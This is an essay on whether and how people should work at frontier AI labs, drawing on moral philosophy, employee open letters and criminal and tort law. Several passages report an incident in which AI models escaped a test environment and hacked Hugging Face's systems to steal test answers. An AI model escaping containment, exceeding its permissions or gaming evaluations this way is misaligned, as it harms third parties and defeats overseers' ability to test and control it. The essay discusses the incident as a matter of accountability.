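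Williams's other objection concerns integrity, by which he roughly means that people's actions come from the commitments their lives are about. Even if opposing chemical weapons is one of George's deepest commitments, utilitarianism requires him to set it aside when what an employer and a rival candidate would do makes taking the job the option with the best consequences. Williams thinks this demand is absurd because it cuts George off from his convictions and the actions that follow from them.

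Glover looked for reasons to refuse in the side effects of refusing, but Williams doubts that such effects can justify George's refusal. The decision is too private to set much of an example. George would feel bad about taking the job, but a utilitarian can give those feelings little weight, because on that view they are irrational if taking the job has the best results.

A utilitarian might accuse George of moral self-indulgence for staying out of weapons research while a keener chemist makes deadlier weapons. Williams calls this the charge of squeamishness and answers that it adds no new consideration. The utilitarian is only asking George to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, as one man's discomfort weighed against many people's lives. George can refuse, because his reluctance expresses a judgement about chemical weapons and is not just an unpleasant sensation.

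The charge of self-indulgence fits a researcher who turns down a job at a lab mainly so that she can think of herself as pure, but one who declines because of what the lab's models might do to other people is no more self-indulgent than someone who refuses to steal.

Integrity is a weaker reason to refuse when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example, the average employee of a lab that made the world safer saved 80,000 lives in expectation. It would be hard to justify putting one's own commitments ahead of those lives. But a real employee cannot know that the figure is right, or even that the job saves lives, and the case for refusing is stronger when the benefit is less certain.

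Integrity can also be a reason to join. Carlsmith had spent years studying how to prevent an AI catastrophe before he went to Anthropic, so his work there may express his deepest commitment. Someone who sincerely wanted AI to replace humanity could also build it with integrity. Williams's argument therefore helps explain why George may refuse, but George still needs a separate reason to think chemical weapons are wrong.

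### Doing what a wiser world would forbid

*Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* says that in a morally perfect world, we would never have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. Carlsmith has a similar idea of a wiser world, which would not yet let any company build superintelligence.

However, he is not necessarily admitting to a wrong in this one. His view that some people are right to work at AI companies puts him closer to Nielsen than to Walzer. Someone who joins a lab despite believing that it violates people's rights is claiming that the violation is necessary. That claim is much harder to defend for an AI company than for Walzer's politician.

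The politician holds public office and acts in the public's name, but his authority has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture the debtor, even if that is the only way to get the money. The public did not choose Amodei or Altman. Jim has a better claim to be acting for others, because the villagers are begging him to accept the captain's offer.

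Private people can still have dirty hands. Eggert thinks this can happen wherever duties conflict, and the encyclopedia suggests the case of a mother trying to keep her children alive in a desperate refugee camp. But the mother may have no authority to turn to, whereas AI companies can ask governments to decide. An alignment researcher who joins a lab to make its models safer also claims much less than the company does, because she is deciding where to work while the company is deciding what risk everyone will face.

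Another problem for companies is that they helped create the emergency. Eggert describes a person who must get her hands dirty "through no fault of her own", and Walzer's politician had opposed the war from the start. Each time an AI company releases a better model, it gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI before they set up a competitor. A recruit who joined last month did none of this, and so may be able to plead necessity when the founders cannot.

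People who helped to cause an emergency still have to decide what to do next. A leader who wants to end an unjust war, even one she started, may have to continue it for a time because a sudden withdrawal would endanger innocent people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that her appeal to necessity is unconvincing unless she also tries to change the circumstances that created the necessity. A lab would fail this test if it blamed the race with other labs for its choices while lobbying against rules that would slow them all down.

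The philosopher Victor Tadros goes further and defends joining a war one knows to be unjust in order to make it less brutal. According to the encyclopedia, one soldier probably couldn't restrain an army enough to make up for the wrongs he would have to commit or condone. An alignment researcher has better prospects, because her job is to make the model safer and she can resign if the company ignores her. But she may still be unable to restrain the company much.

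### Where the reasoning stops

Walzer later restricted dirty hands to supreme emergencies, in which a whole community faces destruction. He thought such an emergency justified Britain's deliberate bombing of German civilians early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely, but that Britain went on bombing cities after this justification had lapsed. Human extinction is grave enough to count as a supreme emergency, but a lab that relies on this justification needs to be able to tell when it no longer applies.

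The risk-reduction argument does not contain a limit of its own. In the original example, the careful lab lowered the total risk by two percentage points. Suppose that the race becomes far more reckless, so that the rivals' risk is 60% and the lab's is 50%, while the lab still has a 25% chance of being first. The total is then

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.575, or 57.5%.

Without the lab, the risk would be 60%. The lab now lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, so the argument supports the lab more strongly than before, even though the lab would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it came first. The same reasoning can justify almost any level of danger as long as the lab's rivals are worse.

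Weber noticed a similar pattern in politics. People who had preached against violence would call for one last violent deed to end all violence, and German officers told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. A lab can likewise say each time that it needs one last powerful model to learn how to make AI safe.

A limit on the risk a lab itself creates, whatever its rivals do, would stop this escalation, though it might mean giving up a chance to lower the total risk. The lab could also revise the limit when the time came to obey it. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race when it should, despite the commercial pressure.

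### When refusal changes something

The online appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges staff to resign at once. One reader, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50%, replied that staff should stay because their replacements would probably be almost as good at making models more capable and would care much less about the danger. The reader hoped that concerned staff would remain until many of them could jointly press their employers for a pause.

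The appeal's author then suggested a strike, or a union, to demand that labs drop capabilities research in favour of alignment. The reader thought strikers would just lose their jobs if they acted now, but might accomplish something in a year or two. The author expected that companies wouldn't risk firing expensive researchers because it would look too bad. The reader liked the idea of a union but worried that it might put salaries ahead of human survival.

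Refusal is most likely to change something when it is public, when the people who refuse are hard to replace, and when they act before the work is finished. Rotblat left Los Alamos quietly and influenced nobody there, while Coxon's resignation drew public replies from senior colleagues. Williams could dismiss the example George would set because few people would hear of it, but that reason does not apply to Coxon. A group that refuses together can also slow a project, even if losing one engineer would barely affect it.

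However, the people most willing to refuse may be the ones who make the lab careful. Suppose they all leave the careful lab in the original example, and its risk rises from 12% to the rivals' 20%. If it still has a 25% chance of being first, the total risk rises from 18% to 20%. The resignations make the world safer only if the reaction to them, such as new laws or more caution elsewhere, brings the total risk below 18%.

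The harm done by resigning depends on who leaves. When a pretraining researcher resigns, the lab loses skill at making models more capable, and perhaps someone who urged caution in meetings. When an alignment researcher resigns, the lab loses some of its ability to prevent its models from causing harm. The lab may also lose the people who would have organised a later protest, so that those who remain are less likely to object when the danger is clearer.

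Waiting for that day is also risky. Staff who wait gain more shares and friends at the company, and may decide each year that the time has not yet come. Meanwhile, their work makes the models more capable. A strike avoids some of these problems because strikers withhold their work without giving up their places to less careful people, at least until the company dismisses them. Staff could also pledge to stop work once, say, half of their colleagues had signed the pledge, so that no one would have to act alone. The company could still replace them if it had enough time and willing applicants.

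## What someone who takes part still owes

A researcher who has decided to join a frontier lab must still choose a job there, and later decide what to say about the danger and when to leave. The risk-reduction argument justifies the work only while the work lowers the risk, so a good reason for joining can stop applying.

### Choosing the work

A new employee by default strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so the first duty is to find work that counteracts this effect. A job with "safety" in its title may not do so. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and he admits that this may do little about the main danger. The objection is that anyone can write an instruction not to kill everybody, while the hard part is building an AI that follows instructions at all. He gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying.

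A safety job can also change gradually. Someone discussing such jobs at OpenAI doubted that the company would openly move a committed safety researcher to capabilities work. But it is often unclear whether a task is safety or capabilities work, and employees don't want to fight over every marginal case. They start by asking how much a project would help safety, and end up asking whether they are sure it will never help. A researcher could guard against this by describing the job to a friend in the first week and again a year later, and asking the friend whether it is still the same job.

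### Deciding in advance when to leave

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that it would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear he spoke only for himself. If he can no longer do roughly the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. This condition is useful because he can tell for himself when it has been met.

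Setting a condition about the danger itself is harder. Karnofsky would not name a level of capability at which he would stop, because he thinks capability is the wrong thing to measure. If there were a strong enough case that an extremely powerful AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause. If nobody could tell whether it was, his decision would depend on whether stopping would frighten governments into regulating or rivals would dismiss it and carry on.

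Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes this from "burning a lead", where a company that is ahead slows down without falling behind. One reason he lists for dropping out is that a company may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. This reason would hold however rivals responded.

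Carlsmith names no threshold either. In his case for Anthropic, he weighs the good the company can do against its contribution to the race, and that balance could change even if no model reaches a particular test score.

Another weakness of fixed thresholds is that someone has to decide when a company has crossed one. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the threshold, but that OpenAI had not confirmed whether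 it had.

Still, an employee who hasn't set conditions for resigning will have to decide under pressure, with shares and friends at stake. A compromise is to write down events that would trigger a review instead of a resignation. For example, if the company released a model against the written advice of its safety team, the employee would have to explain to two named people outside the industry why they were staying. They could still talk themselves into staying, but other people would hear their reasons.

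### Saying what one believes

The public cannot object to a danger that the builders discuss only among themselves. Staff have seen the unreleased models, so they can warn with more authority than most outsiders, but people can easily suspect them of advertising. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", according to Fortune (2024). He also said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish.

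Some people don't say all they want, for tactical reasons. Leahy and Gabe describe meeting many who would like progress towards AGI to stop but think this is infeasible, so they ask for something milder in order to be taken seriously, while avoiding outright lies. If enough people do this, each of them will underestimate how many others agree.

The largest attempt to speak out together was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that lab employees published on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the letter asks the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI development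 deliberately, though it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, as shown in a list that akrolsmir (2026) copied from *Pacing the Frontier*.

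Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks the letter plays down the danger. The letter opens by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replies that experts are arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, it would close immediately. He also complains that "emerging risks" is ambiguous, because readers may think of models that hack other companies while signatories may mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is too soft but defends the ambiguity, because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

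A mild joint letter does less harm if the people who sign it also state their own views. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, commented that building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz, at Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment.

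### Objecting inside the company

An employee who objects internally can reach the people who make the decision and discuss confidential details with them. This works only if staff can do it without losing their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI #8*, says he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from spies. OpenAI later fired him. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI.

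Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

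The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

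Wang says OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about a model that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since people can break a rule in good faith while a company is still writing it. A lab needs to keep some secrets, including any that would help someone steal a dangerous model. But if staff don't know why their colleagues were fired, they may avoid contact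 with outside evaluators even when it is permitted. The three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would be sensible even if the company was right to fire them.

### Refusing particular tasks

An employee who loses an argument can refuse the disputed work and keep doing the rest of the job. A researcher might agree to test a model for dangerous abilities but refuse to help make it better at hacking. But the company can usually give the task to someone else. The person who described how safety jobs drift also asked how many times a junior engineer could say no before being fired.

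Refusals carry more weight when many people make them together. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the Department of War that Anthropic had rejected. In the letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". But they were making a request to their employers, and a company can ignore a request more easily than it can replace hundreds of engineers who have stopped work.

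### Supporting limits on one's own employer

People who say they build AI only because others would build it recklessly have a particular reason to want rules that bind everyone, including their own company. Carlsmith thinks that AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear standards. He also warns that international limits could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian states.

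Karnofsky and Carlsmith disagree about how much cooperation between rivals could achieve. Carlsmith thinks two countries in a race may be like the two labs in the earlier example, each with good reason to hold back if it expects the other to. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejects the idea that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. He thinks many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that little would change if the safety-minded ones withdrew. If he is right, voluntary restraint will achieve little, but a law could still restrain companies that want to race, at least within one country.

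Signing the July letter did little to test this duty. The letter binds no company, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Supporting a rule that one's employer opposes takes more independence. One reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic observed that many of the company's staff seemed to share his views but that these views did not appear to guide its lobbying, and suggested that staff press the policy team. Another asked why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as several lab employees had. Carlsmith answered that he supported the right kind of global ban but first wanted to work out what sort of public support a safe technology should need.

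### Leaving quietly or in public

Rotblat left Los Alamos without being allowed to explain himself, while Coxon published his reasons. Leaving quietly ends a person's contribution and protects friendships and future jobs, but it gives colleagues and the public no reasons to consider. A public departure can start a debate, though the person may be unable to reveal the evidence that would settle it. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. Before signing a contract, anyone joining a lab should therefore find out what they could say after leaving.

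When Brundage left OpenAI, he published a long explanation that criticised AI companies in general more than OpenAI itself, and he thanked Altman for comments on a draft. This kept him on good terms with the company, but a reader could easily miss how worried he was.

Someone who believes the danger is serious can respond honestly without leaving. Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith all signed the July letter. Coxon resigned six weeks later, while Hubinger and Carlsmith stayed.

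### How outsiders should treat people who stay

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agrees with Soares that critics should state their technical judgements about AI more bravely, but he thinks they should also condemn the people who build it. He includes safety staff, whose work he dismisses as public relations. Miller argues that people judge persons as well as acts, and that if you did not denounce someone who threatened your children, nobody would believe the threat was real. He wants to shame and ostracise lab employees, then offer them redemption if they expose their employers and join the fight against superintelligence.

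One critic of the labs answered that it is better to call the work evil than the worker. Calling someone evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually, and seriously wrongs them if the charge is false. Miller replied that a decade of friendly persuasion had failed while salaries and risks kept rising. Another participant believed that most staff at the big AI companies were doing something morally forbidden but doubted that most were bad people, since many might behave well in other circumstances.

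Soares's complaint about the July letter shows that critics can speak plainly without attacking anyone's character. He criticises the letter sentence by sentence and says what he thinks the danger is. A signatory can reply with a different estimate, but someone who has just been called a traitor to the species has little reason to keep talking. An alignment researcher at OpenAI reacted in much this way to comparisons with Nazis. He said he worked there precisely because he took the risk seriously, and that he was open to other opinions but would not look forward to dealing with people who made such comparisons.

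People can sincerely disagree about risk without being wicked. An engineer who has studied the evidence and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% may be badly mistaken, but is not knowingly gambling with everyone's life. This defence is weaker for someone who puts the chance at 10%.

Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about judging a named employee, because they rarely know whether that person is replaceable, what they argue for in meetings or how their work affects the risk. A more permissive view is that outsiders should leave individual career choices alone, but people usually do that because the consequences of a career fall mainly on the person who chooses it, and the consequences of this work could fall on everyone. Outsiders can ask employees to explain themselves, and can criticise types of work, such as pretraining, without knowing who does them.

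Nobody seems to have measured whether stigma slows the labs. It could make recruitment harder, but it will most affect people who care what safety advocates think of them, and they may be the ones who make a lab more careful. One participant who considered the labs' work potentially the worst atrocity in history still respected some of their employees. He said they all understood that their mistakes could do unprecedented harm.

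## Recklessness in law and in morals

In criminal law, someone who notices a danger and goes ahead anyway may be reckless, which is more serious than negligence, the most that someone who fails to notice the danger can be guilty of. Lab employees' understanding of how much harm their mistakes could do therefore counts against them in law, though critics may respect them for it.

### Four kinds of fault

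American lawyers often start from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a draft criminal code that the institute adopted in 1962. The Code has no legal force of its own, but it influenced the criminal codes of 34 states. It recognises four kinds of fault, which determine how serious a crime a killing is.

| Fault | Meaning | Crime if someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | The person aims to cause death | Murder |
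| **Knowledge** | The person is practically certain that death will result | Murder |
| **Recklessness** | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of death | Manslaughter, or murder if the person shows extreme indifference to human life |
| **Negligence** | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Negligent homicide |

Recklessness also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, while negligence requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. An engineer who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe is not trying to cause it and is not practically certain it will happen, so recklessness is the most serious fault a prosecutor could realistically allege.

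English law also requires awareness. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop and left them to burn out. The fire spread to the building and caused about £1 million of damage. Under the rule at the time, a person could be reckless by failing to notice an obvious risk. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that rule and, according to the High Court of Australia's summary, held that foresight of the consequences was essential. A person in England is now reckless about a result if they know it might happen and taking the risk is unreasonable given what they know. Unlike the American test, the English test does not require the risk to be substantial or the deviation to be gross, so it is easier to meet in those respects.

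### Endangering people without hurting them

A person can be guilty of reckless endangerment even if no one is hurt, whereas a manslaughter charge requires a death. The Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* makes the crime a felony if the person creates a grave risk of death and shows a depraved indifference to human life.

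Typical examples of reckless endangerment are firing a gun towards a place where people might be, or fleeing the police with an unwilling passenger in the car. The driver is guilty even if the passenger is unhurt. Reckless endangerment is therefore the charge that best fits a danger of human extinction, since a court could hear the case only before the extinction happened.

### A developer who admits the danger

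Suppose a prosecutor charges the head of an AI lab who, like Hubinger, has publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. That public estimate would show what the defendant knew about the risk, which prosecutors usually have to infer from emails and witnesses.

The defence could still argue that the estimate covers the whole industry over many years, while the charge concerns only the defendant's conduct. In the earlier example, the careful lab's chance of causing the disaster was 3%, and the risk from its latest model alone might be far lower. A developer can consistently believe that AI may kill everyone and that this model will not. The prosecutor would need evidence about the model itself, such as an internal warning that nobody knew whether the company could control it.

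The Code sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. Jurors have to consider the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so they could call a 3% chance of killing everyone substantial even if they would ignore a 3% chance of a broken window.

The argument would mostly be about whether the risk was justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's drafters, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient. He is not reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has "no other, safer chance". Defenders of the labs already use this comparison, but the prosecutor could reply that there was a safer chance, because the company could have stopped and spent its money campaigning for a law to stop everyone.

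The developer could be reckless even if she sincerely thought the gamble was worth it. *Recklessness* describes someone who takes a risk that she considers reasonable but reasonable people do not. Her awareness of the risk is a matter of her own state of mind, but others judge whether the risk was reasonable.

The jury would also have to find that the developer's conduct was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. The developer might point out that every frontier lab trains models like this one. The prosecutor might answer that the standard is the conduct of law-abiding people, and that a risk does not become acceptable because every company in the industry takes it. The Code's drafters admitted that no formula could settle such a dispute, and wrote that the jury must ultimately decide whether to condemn the conduct.

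The burden of proof would help the developer in a criminal trial. A prosecutor must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including that the risk was unjustifiable. A lab might argue that the risk was justified because its work makes the world safer. That depends partly on how its rivals react to it, which nobody can measure. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt the lab's argument, but it is also a reason to acquit.

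### The choice of evils

The developer could also argue that breaking the law was the lesser evil. Under the Code, conduct is justifiable if the person believes it necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law is meant to prevent, unless lawmakers have already ruled out that justification. The commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* gives the example of someone who drives at night without proper lights to fetch help for a fire. It adds that the defence could cover a ship's crew who throw some passengers out of an overloaded boat to save many more.

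The choice-of-evils defence is limited for people who helped to cause the emergency. Suppose a man carelessly lets a bonfire spread towards a village, then burns down a neighbour's barn to stop it. He has a defence to the charge of deliberately burning the barn. But if he was reckless in starting the fire, he cannot use that defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. The same limit applies to someone who recklessly misjudges whether the act is necessary.

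This limit matters to AI companies because the most likely charges against them are crimes of recklessness. A founder who recklessly helped to start the race could not plead that the race left no choice. A recent recruit did not start the race but could still lose the defence by accepting the company's claims about its rivals while knowing that those claims might well be wrong.

The developer could not rely on a statute like this in most American courts. Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that Congress and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that the states that have enacted one restrict it heavily. Hawaii, for example, requires the harm to be imminent. A lab that expects a rival to build a dangerous system in three years would struggle to meet that condition.

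English judges have rejected a similar plea from an opponent of nuclear weapons. In a case quoted by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2018), a protester had damaged a fence at Aldermaston, where Britain makes nuclear warheads, to try to halt production. The judge answered that she had no immediate need to act as she did and had other means of pursuing her aim. Someone who damaged a data centre to stop a training run could expect the same answer. So could a company that said it had to build a dangerous model because no government had restrained its competitors, when it was free to ask for that restraint.

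### Why a prosecution is unlikely

According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, developers currently face a low risk of prosecution for harm their models cause. In the best-known precedent, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known of the defect and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a video stream.

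Prosecutors won a conviction against Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings, and the dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, about 30 times. The state's supreme court held that a person can be guilty of murder without intending to kill if they know their conduct endangers someone's life and consciously disregard the danger. Just Security concludes that an AI developer would probably have to ignore similarly specific and repeated warnings before a prosecution could succeed.

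AI companies have begun to receive such warnings. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot" and that outside investigators found around 700 AI agents had taken part. A company that let it happen again would look more like Knoller. But a record of hacking is much better evidence that a model will hack than that it will kill everyone. American courts are used to punishing people for doing roughly what has already killed someone, and AI has never caused human extinction.

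Some people who want the labs stopped think existing law could still be enough. They compare the companies to a builder who uses poor materials in a bridge, or to an owner who fails to restrain a dangerous pet, and would cite deaths to which chatbots have already contributed. They admit that such a case would be highly unusual. It would be strongest against a company that had skipped a precaution its own engineers recommended, because the court could then judge ordinary carelessness without having to predict the future of AI.

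Causation is another obstacle if people have died. Under the Code, conduct causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. If terrorists killed thousands of people with a weapon that a company's AI helped them design, the company could argue that they would otherwise have used a rival's model. Replaceability is a weak moral excuse, but it might help the company in court. The company could also blame the terrorists. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was discussing software for digital assets, but added that the law was neutral between technologies.

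An engineer could in principle share the company's guilt. An accomplice normally has to want the crime to happen, and few people at a lab want a catastrophe. But where a crime consists of causing a result, such as a death, the Code requires only that the engineer meant to help with the conduct and was reckless about the death. Resigning would not by itself end the engineer's complicity. Before the crime happens, accomplices must also make their earlier help useless, warn the authorities in time, or otherwise make a proper effort to prevent it. Rotblat's silent departure from Los Alamos would not have been enough, but Coxon's public warning might count as part of such an effort.

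Training a powerful model is also lawful in itself, and governments buy the resulting models. A prosecutor would have to convince a jury that the ordinary business of some of the country's most valuable companies is a crime.

### Proposals to change the law

Slabe proposes a new crime because an AI is not a legal person and cannot be guilty of a crime, though a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several. His model is a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Under his version, if a prosecutor proved that a company's AI caused harm above a set threshold, the company would be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. The rule would also apply to systems a company used only internally.

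This would shift part of the burden of proof to the company, which holds most of the evidence. Slabe rejects criminal liability that allows no such defence, because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Liability would still require a harm to occur first, so the law could prevent extinction only by making companies more careful after smaller disasters, or for fear of them.

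In a civil lawsuit, a person injured by an AI would usually have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and American courts do not count building the system at all as such a failure. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms however careful they had been. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that the law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger this way. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) made a similar case after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins.

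Strict liability cannot make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a company causes a smaller, related harm. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion. Since the accident has only a one in ten chance of happening, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages when it does happen to make the company bear that expected cost.

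No company could pay damages calculated this way for a risk of human extinction. If the 0.1% chance were of killing eight billion people, and the court valued each life at $10 million, it would have to add $800 trillion. Weil therefore also wants to require companies to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that could not get this insurance would not be allowed to train or release the model. Unlike the lab's staff, the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the danger, at least for disasters that left survivors to file claims.

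In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil acknowledges that current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never happened. Legislation is the likelier way to change this. In the discussion of the summary, he conceded that his plan would work poorly if small accidents seldom preceded large ones, and that a company might eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore impose the heaviest damages where the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

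In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Weil is replying to scholars who think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over.

Strict liability would treat the careful lab rather harshly in one respect, because the lab would pay for the harm it caused and get no credit for disasters it prevented its rivals from causing. But if the rivals faced the same rule, their greater carelessness would cost them more, giving the careful lab an advantage. Rivals in countries without such a rule would escape these costs. Under both Weil's and Slabe's proposals, liability would not depend on what the developer believed. This is an advantage, because if prosecutors used published estimates of extinction risk as proof of recklessness, companies would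 soon tell their staff to stop publishing them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the summer of 2026 but not yet law, would require companies to report incidents and submit to independent audits. By 4 December it was one of three major proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

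The cases against OpenAI concern more ordinary harms. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation because ChatGPT helped someone plan a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Florida sued the company in June and eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

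### Whether believing in the danger adds to the blame

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think that people's culpability depends on how much risk they believe they are imposing on others and on their reasons for imposing it. On their view, someone who doesn't notice a risk is not culpable for it, even if a reasonable person would have noticed.

Two hypothetical engineers do the same work at a lab with 2,000 staff, and both took the job for the salary. The first thinks there is a 3% chance that the lab will kill everyone, which is 240 million expected deaths, or 120,000 per employee. The second thinks the chance is one in 100,000, or 40 expected deaths per employee. By Alexander and Ferzan's standard, the first engineer is far more culpable because she knowingly accepts a much larger risk for the same pay. Her colleague may still be culpable, since a salary is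 a weak justification for 40 expected deaths, but he may also believe that the lab's medical discoveries will save many more people than that.

Suppose the worried engineer joined because she thinks the lab lowers the total risk. If that is a good enough reason, she is not culpable at all, and her colleague, who works only for the money, may be more to blame. Believing in the danger therefore increases a builder's blame only if the builder's reasons are too weak to justify the work. The reason also has to be the one she acts on. If she would stay in the job after concluding that the lab made things worse, her belief that it helps does little to excuse her.

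Many people will dislike the verdict on the first pair because it seems to reward the engineer who worries less. Part of the answer is that the confident engineer could still be negligent under the Code if he missed a risk that any reasonable person in his position would have seen, though that would be hard to show while experts disagree so widely about AI. The worried engineer is also more useful to others because she is more likely to insist on precautions and warn the public.

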